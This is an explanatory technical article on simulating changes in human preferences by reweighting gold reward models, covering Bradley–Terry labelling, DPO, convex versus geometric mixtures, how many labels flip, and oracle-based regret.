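# Simulating changes in human preferences by reweighting gold reward models

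## What does it mean to simulate a change in preferences with reward models?

Simulating a change in preferences with reward models tests whether a language model trained to suit one set of priorities still serves people with different ones. Researchers add up scores from reward models, which are programs that score answers, using chosen weights. They train a language model on the weighted total, then judge it under different weights instead of recruiting people with different priorities. Most of the method's parts come from the ordinary process developers use to turn language models into assistants.

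### How language models learn from comparisons

A language model trained only to predict text is an unreliable assistant, so developers train it further on human judgements. These are often comparisons, because people usually find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Each comparison gives a *preference pair*, which is a prompt with two answers, one labelled as better. Typically the model produces both answers and an annotator picks one.

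A *reward model* turns many such choices into a scoring rule. It is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, and developers train it so that preferred answers get higher numbers than rejected ones. This requires some assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

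Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r$ is the reward, and the left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$. The difference between the two answers' rewards is the *reward gap*. When the gap is zero, the annotator is equally likely to pick either answer. The annotator picks the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time when the gap is 1, and 95% of the time when it is 3. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every answer's reward would not change the predicted choices. This model leaves out much of what shapes human judgement. As the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, real labels also reflect ambiguity, fatigue, the task instructions, and the annotators' expertise and disagreements about values.

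In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way to use a reward model, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually the version it started as. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Their argument starts from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution: the best model takes each answer's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and rescales. Solving this for $r$ gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. In a reward gap that extra term cancels.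 Putting what remains into the Bradley–Terry formula yields the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad s_\theta(y) = \beta\,\big[\ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The average is over preference pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, and the reference model is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The quantity $s_\theta(y)$ replaces the reward and is high when the model being trained gives an answer a higher probability than the reference model does. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest updates for pairs that the model currently orders wrongly.

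The labels are the only information in the loss about which of two answers is better. If the annotators cared mostly about thoroughness, the model learns to prioritize thoroughness for everyone who later uses it.

### Fixed data, varied people

Preference data record the choices that particular annotators made at a particular time. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) points out that the training data stay fixed while users' preferences vary with region, demographic group, language and cultural trends.

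*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among prepared answers to everyday prompts, and found that preferences varied widely within each country. In the paper's example, a user writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others would want a secular one, and neither group is mistaken. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao et al., 2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany on a shared pool of answers, then used DPO to train models on different groups' ratings. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on different groups' ratings behaved differently.

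The same person's preferences can also change over time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had about 2,000 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Each participant's chatbot kept the same manner throughout. In the first session, participants rated warm, relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than cool, formal ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, while helpfulness ratings stayed stable.

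A reported shift in taste may still not show up in preference pairs. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million blind votes on pairs of models that never changed. The share of voters who called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. People had become harder to please without changing which answer they picked, and a preference pair records only that choice.

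If preferences change and the model does not, the harm may go beyond poor service. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a society in which everyone has an AI assistant. In this model, assistants that closely follow an outdated picture of their users' values can keep those users from adapting as circumstances change.

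The ideal experiment for testing how a language model handles changed preferences would keep the same annotators, prompts and answers, and change only what the annotators care about. Researchers can't do this. They can give annotators a rubric that puts harmlessness first, but the labels then show how well the annotators apply the rubric, not what they want.

In practice, an experimenter can recruit other people, as Ali and colleagues did, or wait for participants' preferences to change, as Kirk and colleagues did. But other people differ in more than their priorities. For example, two raters who care equally about avoiding toxic language may disagree about which sentences are toxic. Waiting is slow, and the experimenter cannot choose how the preferences will change. There is also little data from outside a few countries. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces its own global dataset, reports that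 PRISM, an earlier multi-country dataset, has nine respondents from India, nine from Japan and one from Brazil.

### Where the gold reward model came from

Research on a different problem produced a way around these limits. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to measure how real quality changes when a model is trained so hard to get a high reward score that its real quality starts to fall. They needed to know the real quality at many points in training, for many sizes of reward model, and that many human labels would have cost too much.

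So they replaced the humans with a *gold* reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project, and defined its scores as the truth. They used it to score pairs of answers and always marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred, which produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons. They held back a tenth of these for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The proxies represented the imperfect reward models that developers get from human data.

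A gold reward model is a reward model whose scores an experiment treats as the true human preferences. An experimenter can therefore look up the true score of any answer at any time, which is impossible with people.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the set-up from openly available parts, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters. It also ran a version with 25% of the pairs deliberately mislabelled, because human annotators typically agree with each other only 60–75% of the time. The method has also been used outside chatbots. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses a known reward function to label pairs of imagined action sequences for reinforcement learning.

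Synthetic labels cost less than human labels but don't always match them. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) replaced the human labels on a large set of chatbot comparisons with an AI judge's verdicts, which matched the human labels 68% of the time. This discrepancy matters once someone applies the results to real users, but not within a gold-reward experiment, where no one claims to be measuring people's preferences.

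### From one gold reward to several

In the work of Gao and colleagues the gold reward never changes. To simulate a change in preferences, researchers use several gold rewards, label the training data with one set of weights, and evaluate the trained model with another. Xu and colleagues do this with two component rewards and a mixture of them:

$$r_\alpha = \alpha \, r_1 + (1-\alpha)\, r_2$$

Let $r_1$ score helpfulness and $r_2$ score harmlessness. Suppose a user asks which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Answer A names the combinations and the gases they give off. Answer B advises the user to keep all products apart and read the labels. The scores below are invented for illustration.

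| | Helpfulness ($r_1$) | Harmlessness ($r_2$) | Mixture at $\alpha = 0.8$ | Mixture at $\alpha = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Answer B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The whole procedure then has five steps.

1. **Choose the component rewards.** The researcher picks a reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, checks that their scores run on comparable scales, and declares both to be gold.
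2. **Set the training weights.** With $\alpha_0 = 0.8$, the simulated annotators care four times as much about a point of helpfulness as about a point of harmlessness.
3. **Generate and label the pairs.** A language model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and the mixture reward scores them. For the cleaning products the reward gap is 1.7 − 0.7 = 1.0 in favour of A, so under the Bradley–Terry model A gets the label "better" with a probability of 73%. (Some experimenters give it to the higher score every time.)
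4. **Train on the labels.** The researcher runs DPO on the pairs. The training data contain the answers and the labels but neither the scores nor the weights, just as a developer who buys human labels never sees the priorities behind them.
5. **Evaluate under other weights.** The trained model answers prompts that were not in its training data, and the researcher scores these answers with $r_\alpha$ for a range of values of $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.2$ answer B beats A by half a point, so a model that has learned to write answers like A now loses by it.

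The last step takes very little compute. Once the researcher has an answer's helpfulness and harmlessness scores, they can use arithmetic to calculate its score under any other weights, so they can test one trained model against dozens of simulated populations in an afternoon.

Researchers can also use components other than helpfulness and harmlessness. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on labels that put a weight of 0.1 on the anger in a text and 0.9 on the fear, then evaluated it as they shifted the weight towards anger. They wanted to compare ordinary DPO with variants designed to withstand such shifts. Sahu and Wells (2025), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, reused that test and another from the same work for their own training method.

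### What changes and what stays the same

Researchers use "distribution shift" for several kinds of change, and a change of weights is only one of them. To produce a preference pair, somebody supplies a prompt, a model writes two answers, an annotator prefers one of them, and a label is recorded in the dataset. A change between training and use can occur at more than one of these stages.

The prompts can change even if preferences stay the same. For example, a model trained mostly on casual conversation may answer math questions badly, even if the users asking them want the same things from a response as the annotators did. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) study this case in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. They train on one preference dataset and test on two others, aiming to maintain performance when the prompts are very different from those in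 training.

The labels can be noisy even when the annotators' preferences haven't changed. Some labels are the opposite of what the annotator prefers, because somebody was tired or clicked the wrong button. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) simulates this by flipping 10–30% of the labels before training. Ordinary DPO treats every label as correct, and in the paper's experiments its quality fell steadily as more labels were flipped.

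The preferences themselves can also change, so that a label that was correct for the old users is wrong for the new ones. Reweighting simulates only this kind of change. Training and evaluation use prompts from the same source and the same rule for turning a reward gap into a label, but the reward differs.

Changed preferences are easy to confuse with noisy labels because both leave a dataset in which some labels look wrong to the people who later use the model. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tests training methods against shifts in preferences, which it simulates by flipping labels with a probability of 0.3 or 0.6. But a random flip can reverse any pair, including one in which the first answer is both more helpful and more harmless, so that no $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 could make the second answer better. Changing the weights reverses the order only where helpfulness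 and harmlessness favor different answers, and it does so consistently, so a model could in principle learn something from the reversals about the people who labeled the data.

Another common test of preference shift is to train on one preference dataset and evaluate on a different one. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did this with reward models trained on a weaker model's labels, and found that good results on the first dataset often failed to carry over to others. Such a test has the advantage of using real preference data instead of invented weights. But two datasets usually differ in their prompts, answers and annotators all at once, so when performance drops, it is hard to tell which of these was responsible.

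## How do the weights decide which answer is labelled better?

Which answer is labelled better depends on the weights, the range of the component scores, the rule for combining them, how much chance affects the label, and how often the components disagree. Changing a weight from 0.2 to 0.8 can therefore reverse half of the labels in one dataset and fewer than a tenth in another. Papers usually report the weights but include little else about how the labelling works.

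### Where the component scores come from

A classifier is an easy way to get a component reward. For their emotion test, Xu and colleagues used a public collection of short social-media texts, each tagged with one emotion, and kept five emotions: sadness, joy, love, anger and fear. To create training texts with several emotions, they joined up to three random texts and merged the tags. They then trained GPT-2 to give any text five scores between 0 and 1, one per emotion. It was 84% accurate on texts outside its training data, and its scores for anger and fear became the two component rewards.

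A second copy of GPT-2, trained to write texts of this kind, received the first four tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text and wrote two continuations, which served as the answers. Anger and fear are clearly different criteria, and the test runs on a single graphics card, although sounding frightened is not a useful trait in an assistant.

For a test closer to real use, Xu and colleagues used ArmoRM, the Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model. ArmoRM works in two stages. The first gives an answer 19 scores, for qualities such as honesty, verbosity and safety, and the second combines them into one overall score. An experimenter can set the weights directly by taking two of the 19 scores and skipping the second stage. The name of an objective usually includes the dataset whose ratings it comes from, so ArmoRM has both an "Ultrafeedback-Helpfulness" and a "Helpsteer-Helpfulness",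 which may rank two answers differently. Xu and colleagues mixed truthfulness with complexity, for example, and correctness with helpfulness, always at a weight of 0.5. A Llama model with one billion parameters generated two answers to each prompt.

Researchers can also train a separate reward model for each criterion. Anthropic released about 170,000 dialogues for training a helpful and harmless assistant. Its annotators judged some of the comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, so an experimenter can train one model on each part. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, instead trained a single gold reward model on this dataset. That was enough to study overoptimization, but a single model blends the two criteria in a proportion that experimenters can't adjust afterwards.

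Scores from two separately trained reward models have no common unit. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model learns a gap of 3 between two answers' scores when annotators picked one of them 95% of the time. The gap therefore reflects how consistently annotators chose, not how much the choice mattered to them. If annotators agree about which answer is more harmful but disagree about which is more helpful, the harmlessness scores will spread more widely, and harmlessness will count for more in any mixture.

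### Adding scores or multiplying them

The weighted sum $r_\alpha$ is called a *convex* mixture because its weights are never negative and add up to one. Xu and colleagues also ran the emotion test with a *geometric* mixture:

$$r_\alpha^{\text{geo}} = r_1^{\alpha}\, r_2^{\,1-\alpha}$$

The convex and geometric mixtures both equal $r_1$ at $\alpha = 1$ and $r_2$ at $\alpha = 0$. Between these values, they treat very low scores differently. Suppose one text scores 0.9 for anger and 0.01 for fear, and another scores 0.3 for both. At equal weights, the convex mixture gives the first text 0.455 and the second 0.3, so the first is labelled better. The geometric mixture gives them 0.095 and 0.3, so the second is labelled better. The high anger score makes up for the lack of fear in the convex mixture, but the geometric mixture multiplies the components, so a score near zero on one can outweigh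 a high score on the other.

A larger weight makes the veto stronger. The emotion test's training weights are 0.1 on anger and 0.9 on fear, so an anger score of 0.01 multiplies the total by $0.01^{0.1}$, or about 0.63, while a fear score of 0.01 multiplies it by about 0.016.

A veto has some appeal when one component is harmlessness, since few people would accept instructions for making a poison because the explanation was clear. But the geometric mixture also magnifies differences between scores near zero, and these may be meaningless. Raising a fear score from 0.001 to 0.01 adds less than 0.01 to a convex mixture but, at equal weights, more than triples a geometric one. A classifier with 84% accuracy probably can't reliably distinguish two texts with those scores. People's priorities also may not combine in the way either mixture assumes.

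Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln r_\alpha^{\text{geo}} = \alpha \ln r_1 + (1-\alpha)\ln r_2$$

Geometric mixing is convex mixing of the logarithms of the scores. If the answer with the higher mixed score is always labelled better, any result for convex mixtures also holds for geometric ones, with logarithms in place of the scores. Logarithms require positive numbers, however. Classifier scores are positive, but ordinary reward models often return negative scores, so experiments with them use the convex rule.

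### Does the higher score always win?

The original gold-reward experiments labelled the higher-scoring answer as better. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing the labels at random, with probabilities that depended on the scores, but found the results noisier. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) also label by the higher score in a newer version of the emotion test. Their language model writes eight continuations of each prompt, and the ones that score highest and lowest under the mixture become the preferred and rejected answers. They discard the pair if their scores differ by less than 0.02.

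Zhang and colleagues instead sampled each pair's label from the Bradley–Terry probability given by the gold scores. They then deliberately mislabelled a random 30% of the pairs, following Coste and colleagues. If mislabelling means swapping the two answers, even a pair with a very large reward gap keeps its correct label only 70% of the time.

Sampled labels depend on the overall scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles every gap, so the simulated annotators pick the higher-scoring answer more often, although their priorities haven't changed. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes this using a temperature, a number that divides the gap before it enters the logistic function. Multiplying the scores by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten. At a temperature of zero, the higher-scoring answer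 is always labelled better.

Scores between 0 and 1, such as the emotion classifier's, can differ by at most 1, so the higher-scoring answer is labelled better at most $\sigma(1) \approx 73\%$ of the time.

| Reward gap | Chance that the higher-scoring answer gets the label | Same pair, after multiplying all scores by ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 73% |
| 0.3 | 57% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 99% |
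| 1.0 | 73% | over 99.9% |

Xu and colleagues' paper does not make clear which method they used in the emotion test. In the main text they write that they assign labels using the Bradley–Terry model, which suggests that they sample the labels. In the appendix they write that a "mixed metric derived from the predicted rewards" determines the chosen and rejected answers, which suggests that the answer with the higher mixture score is always labelled better. Their published code ought to settle the question.

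If the labels were sampled from the raw scores, even a pair of answers with the widest possible score gap would get the wrong label 27% of the time. Two simulated annotators with identical priorities would agree about that pair only 61% of the time. This is close to the bottom of the 60–75% range that Coste and colleagues give for human annotators, which covers ordinary pairs as well as obvious ones. If the higher-scoring answer was always labelled better, the training labels contain no noise.

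Labels without noise have a cost of their own, because they do not record how much better the preferred answer was. Gao and colleagues call their labels miscalibrated for this reason, and after the experiments they rescaled their trained reward models to match the gold model's probabilities. In DPO the loss can be worked out directly. Suppose a share $p$ of the labels on some kind of pair favours the first answer, and let $\Delta s = s_\theta(y_1) - s_\theta(y_2)$. The average loss on these pairs is

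$$-\,p \ln \sigma(\Delta s) - (1-p)\ln \sigma(-\Delta s),$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(\Delta s) = p$. With labels sampled from the Bradley–Terry model, $p$ equals $\sigma$ of the reward gap, so the best $\Delta s$ is the reward gap itself. With enough data the model can recover how much better one answer is. If the higher score always wins, $p$ is 1 and the loss keeps falling as $\Delta s$ grows. This happens for a gap of 0.03 just as it does for a gap of 3. Jian and Yang make the same observation about standard DPO, which sets no finite target for the difference.

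In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is worth more than 10. But annotators who always pick the better outcome will rank the prize above the safe result and the safe result above the loss whether the prize is worth 9 or 11, so their labels alone don't show whether to gamble. If the annotators sometimes err, and err less when more is at stake, the values of the outcomes can be inferred from how often the annotators err.

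Sahu and Wells avoid the problem by training the language model to match the reward gap itself, which may include some random error, instead of using binary labels. This works when a reward model is available to supply the gap, but human annotators who only pick the better of two answers do not provide it.

### What a weight of 0.5 really means

The scale of one component relative to the other affects both sampled labels and labels that always go to the higher-scoring answer, while the overall scale affects only sampled labels.

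Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the gaps between two answers on the two components, and let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ be the standard deviations of these gaps across the dataset. Dividing each gap by its standard deviation puts the two on an equal footing. The weights that produce the same labels on these standardized gaps are the *effective weights*:

$$\alpha_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\alpha\,\sigma_1}{\alpha\,\sigma_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma_2}$$

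If the gaps in $r_1$ are typically four times as large as those in $r_2$, a nominal weight of 0.5 acts like 0.8. The simulated annotators then mostly follow $r_1$, although they were meant to weight both criteria equally.

Unequal scales also distort the size of a shift. With equal scales, moving the weight on $r_1$ from 0.2 to 0.8 exactly reverses the simulated population's priorities. If the scale of $r_1$ is four times that of $r_2$, the same move takes the effective weight on $r_1$ from 0.5 to 0.94. The population then starts out balanced, ends up judging almost entirely by $r_1$, and never puts $r_2$ first.

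The usual remedy is to normalize the component scores before mixing them. Dividing each component by its standard deviation helps, but subtracting its mean doesn't affect the labels in a convex mixture, because constants cancel when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's. Gao and colleagues did both, but they had a single gold reward and normalized after the experiments, to make scores from different reward models comparable. With several components, the experimenter has to rescale before labelling and keep the same constants for evaluation. Otherwise the evaluation weights would mean something different for each model tested.

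The choice of standard deviation used to normalize the scores also matters. Harmlessness scores may vary a great deal across a dataset because some prompts ask about weapons and others about recipes. This variation doesn't affect the labels, which compare two answers to the same prompt. Suppose both components have a variance of 1 over the whole dataset, but differences between answers to the same prompt account for 80% of the variance in helpfulness and only 5% of the variance in harmlessness. The helpfulness gaps are then $\sqrt{0.80/0.05} = 4$ times as wide as the harmlessness gaps. Even with normalized scores, helpfulness has an effective weight of 0.8 where the paper will report 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation of the gaps would avoid this.

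Normalization isn't always an improvement. If all the answers in a dataset are about equally harmless, dividing their harmlessness scores by a tiny standard deviation makes trivial differences count as much as real differences in helpfulness. The experimenter has to decide whether a weight applies to a point on the reward model's scale or to a typical difference between two answers, and report the choice. Xu and colleagues describe their ArmoRM objectives as equally weighted and mention no normalization, so the effective weights in those experiments could differ noticeably from 0.5.

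In a geometric mixture, by contrast, multiplying all the values of $r_1$ by a positive constant multiplies every mixture score by the same factor, so the order of the answers stays the same. Adding a positive constant to $r_1$ can change the order, because it raises values near zero that would otherwise pull the mixture score close to zero even when the other rewards are high.

### Which labels can flip

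Under the convex rule, the gap between two answers in the mixture reward is

$$d_\alpha = \alpha\, d_1 + (1-\alpha)\, d_2 .$$

The label goes to the first answer when $d_\alpha$ is positive and to the second when it is negative (or does so more often than not, if chance plays a part). On a unanimous pair, $d_1$ and $d_2$ have the same sign, and so does any weighted average of them, so only a contested pair, on which the components disagree, can flip. Setting $d_\alpha$ to zero gives the weight at which it does:

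$$\alpha^* = \frac{d_2}{d_2 - d_1}$$

In the earlier example about cleaning products, Answer A was ahead by 1.5 points on helpfulness and behind by 1 point on harmlessness. The threshold is therefore $-1/(-1-1.5) = 0.4$. Anyone who gives helpfulness a weight above 0.4 prefers the answer that names the dangerous combinations, and anyone who gives it a lower weight prefers the cautious one. Since $d_\alpha$ changes linearly with $\alpha$, the label of each contested pair flips exactly once as $\alpha$ moves from 0 to 1.

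The weight at which the label flips also depends on the mixing rule. The earlier example had one text with scores of 0.9 for anger and 0.01 for fear, and another with 0.3 for both. Under convex mixing, the label flips at a weight of 0.33 on anger. Under geometric mixing, which uses the logarithms of the scores, it flips at 0.76. A population with a weight of 0.5 on anger would therefore prefer the first text under convex mixing and the second under geometric mixing.

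When labels are sampled, changing the weights can also change the labels of unanimous pairs. If an answer is ahead by 3 points on one component and by 0.5 on the other, the mixed gap is 1.0 at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 2.5 at $\alpha = 0.8$. The same answer is favoured in both cases, but its chance of being labelled better rises from 73% to 92%.

The thresholds recover some of the information that noise-free labels leave out. Each contested pair shows whether the training weight lies above or below that pair's $\alpha^*$. With thousands of pairs at different thresholds, anyone who also had the component scores could estimate the weight closely. A language model in training is given the answers without those scores, so it could at best learn the weight roughly.

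How many labels a change in the weights reverses depends on where the pairs' thresholds lie. Suppose an emotion classifier is so confident that every score is practically 0 or 1. Each contested pair then consists of an angry text without fear and a frightened text without anger, so the gaps are about 1 and −1 and the threshold is about 0.5. Moving the weight from 0.1 to 0.4 would change no labels, while moving it from 0.4 to 0.6 would reverse the label of every contested pair.

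The same reasoning works with more than two components. The mixed gap is the weighted sum of the component gaps, so reweighting can never flip the label on a pair where every component agrees. Agreement gets rarer as components are added. If the gaps were independent, two components would agree on half of all pairs, three on a quarter, and all 19 of ArmoRM's objectives on one pair in 262,144. Many of those objectives are surely correlated, so the real proportion must be much higher.

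### How many labels flip

To estimate the share of labels that flip, assume that the component gaps follow a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution centred on zero. The centring is reasonable if the same model wrote both answers, since it is then arbitrary which one comes first. The mixed gap at the training weights and the mixed gap at the evaluation weights are both sums of the same two Gaussian quantities, so they are jointly Gaussian too. A label flips when they have opposite signs. Let $c$ be the correlation between them. Then

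$$P(\text{flip}) = \frac{\arccos(c)}{\pi}.$$

The formula can be derived geometrically. After suitable rescaling, each pair of answers becomes a point in a plane, and the points are spread evenly in all directions around the origin. The training weights and the evaluation weights each correspond to a direction in the plane, and $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. For each set of weights, a line through the origin at right angles to its direction divides the plane in half. The first answer is labelled better on one side of the line, and the second answer on the other. The two lines cross at the same angle as the directions, $\arccos(c)$, and the labels differ in two opposite wedges of that angle. Together these wedges cover $2\arccos(c)$ of the full circle's $2\pi$, so the labels differ for a fraction $\arccos(c)/\pi$ of the pairs.

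If both component gaps have the same variance and their correlation is $\rho$, moving the weight from $\alpha_0$ to $\alpha$ gives

$$c = \frac{\alpha_0\alpha + (1-\alpha_0)(1-\alpha) + \rho\,[\alpha_0(1-\alpha) + \alpha(1-\alpha_0)]}{\sqrt{v(\alpha_0)\,v(\alpha)}}, \qquad v(a) = a^2 + (1-a)^2 + 2\rho\, a(1-a).$$

For a move from 0.2 to 0.8 this simplifies to $c = (0.32 + 0.68\rho)/(0.68 + 0.32\rho)$. The table gives the resulting shares for this move and a smaller one. It also shows how many pairs are contested, which is the most that any change of weights could flip.

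| Correlation between the component gaps | Contested pairs | Labels that flip, 0.4 to 0.6 | Labels that flip, 0.2 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 67% | 21% | 51% |
| 0 | 50% | 13% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 7% | 21% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 3% | 9% |

The same change in the weights reverses about six times as many labels in the first row as in the last. A change of 0.2 when the gaps correlate at −0.5 reverses exactly as many labels as a change of 0.6 when they correlate at 0.5. The distance between the training weights and the evaluation weights is therefore a poor measure of the size of the shift. Unequal scales also affect how many labels reverse. When the gaps are uncorrelated and one is four times as wide as the other, the change from 0.2 to 0.8 reverses 23% of the labels instead of 34%.

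The correlation depends on the answers as well as on the reward models. If a weak language model writes one sensible answer and one that turns into nonsense, every sensible criterion will favour the first, so the criteria will disagree on few pairs. Helpfulness and harmlessness will favour different answers more often if both answers are competent and differ mainly in how cautious they are. Changing only the model that writes the answers could therefore make the shift much larger or smaller.

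In their ArmoRM experiments, Xu and colleagues trained at a weight of 0.5 and evaluated at weights from 0 to 1. If the gaps are Gaussian with equal variance, moving to either extreme flips half of the contested pairs, which is 25% of all labels if the two objectives are uncorrelated and 7% if they correlate at 0.9. They don't report the correlations. A correct answer is usually also helpful, so the gaps in correctness and helpfulness probably correlate strongly, and changing the weights between them may flip few labels. Truthfulness and complexity are probably less correlated, so the same change in weights could flip many more.

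Jian and Yang's choice of pairs further reduces the shift. They pair the best and worst of eight continuations, whose scores are far apart under the training weights, so changing the weights is less likely to reverse their order. Moving the weight on anger from 0.2 to 0.8, as they did, would flip 34% of labels on random pairs with uncorrelated gaps, but only about 15% on best-and-worst pairs if the scores are Gaussian and uncorrelated.

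Their results suggest that the real share of flipped labels could be lower still. A 0.5-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary DPO ranked the two answers as the labels did for 86.9% of pairs under the training weights and 82.9% after the shift. If the model's mistakes were spread evenly over the pairs, that drop would mean about 5% of the labels had flipped. The share would be higher if the model had already been unsure about the pairs that flipped, which is plausible because those pairs tend to have small gaps. Even so, a four-point drop is hard to reconcile with the complete reversal of priorities that "0.2 to 0.8" suggests.

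Random sampling can hide the flips almost entirely. Suppose two uncorrelated components have scores between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.3, and the experimenter samples labels from the raw mixture at a weight of 0.2. The higher-scoring answer is then labelled better only about 57% of the time. If the experimenter sampled a second set of labels for the same pairs at the same weight, 48.6% of them would differ from the first set by chance. Sampling the second set at a weight of 0.8 would raise this only to 49.3%, even though the underlying preference reverses on a third of the pairs. A model could still learn the difference from a large enough dataset, since the noise averages out, but it would need far more pairs than if the higher-scoring answer were always labelled better.

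These estimates would be unnecessary if papers reported the share of flipped labels. Relabelling the training pairs under the evaluation weights and counting how many labels flip takes a few lines of code and doesn't require assuming that the gaps are Gaussian. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Jian and Yang report that count.

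## What can be measured when the true preferences are known?

An experimenter who sets the preferences can find out how well a model could have done under them, which is not possible in a study of real users. To do this, the experimenter trains another model for the new weights and compares the first model with it.

### Relabelling, oracle policies and regret

The experimenter relabels the training pairs under the evaluation weights and runs DPO again with the same starting model and settings. This produces an *oracle policy*, whose score shows roughly what was attainable.

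A model's *regret* is the gap between the best attainable score under the evaluation weights and the model's own score. Suppose a model scores 0.70 under its training weights and 0.50 under new ones. If the oracle policy scores 0.55 under the new weights, learning from the wrong labels accounts for only 0.05 of the 0.20 drop. The other 0.15 arises because it is harder to score well under the new weights.

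An oracle policy is itself a trained model, so an unlucky training run can leave it scoring lower than the model it is supposed to beat, which makes regret negative. Training each oracle several times with different random seeds shows how much of a small regret could be due to chance.

The experimenter can also vary the size of the shift, either by training a single model and evaluating it at weights further and further from $\alpha_0$, or by keeping the evaluation weights fixed and training models at various distances from them. Equal steps in $\alpha$ can flip very different numbers of labels, so it makes more sense to choose weights that flip, say, 5%, 10% and 20% of them.

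### A sweep over many weights contains two numbers

A typical chart of results has the evaluation weight on the horizontal axis and one curve per training method. Under convex mixing, those curves have a very simple shape. Let $V_\pi(\alpha)$ be the average mixture reward of a trained model $\pi$ over the test prompts. The model's answers don't depend on the weights the experimenter later applies to them, so

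$$V_\pi(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\alpha r_1 + (1-\alpha) r_2] = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_1] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_2].$$

This is a straight line. It starts at the model's average $r_2$ when $\alpha$ is 0 and ends at its average $r_1$ when $\alpha$ is 1. A sweep over eleven weights, or a thousand, therefore contains only two numbers per model. (With $k$ components it contains $k$.)

In an imaginary emotion test, $r_1$ is anger and $r_2$ is fear. Model A averages 0.2 on anger and 0.8 on fear, and model B averages 0.45 and 0.6. With weight $\alpha$ on anger, their average scores are $0.8 - 0.6\alpha$ and $0.6 - 0.15\alpha$. These lines cross where $0.2 = 0.45\alpha$, at $\alpha \approx 0.44$. Model A is better below that weight and model B is better above it. The threshold of a contested pair is calculated the same way, with two answers instead of two models.

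A chart of these lines would show B ahead at 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, but all six results follow from B's higher anger score and its moderately lower fear score, so they should not be counted as separate wins. The chart would also make the crossing point look more certain than it is. If the difference between the models on each component has an independent standard error of 0.02, the 95% interval for the crossing runs from about 0.38 to 0.51.

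Xu and colleagues evaluated their emotion models over a range of weights under both mixing rules. With the geometric mixture, the average score is a curve:

$$V_\pi^{\text{geo}}(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_1^{\alpha} r_2^{1-\alpha}\big], \qquad \frac{d^2 V_\pi^{\text{geo}}}{d\alpha^2} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_1^{\alpha} r_2^{1-\alpha}(\ln r_1 - \ln r_2)^2\big] \ge 0.$$

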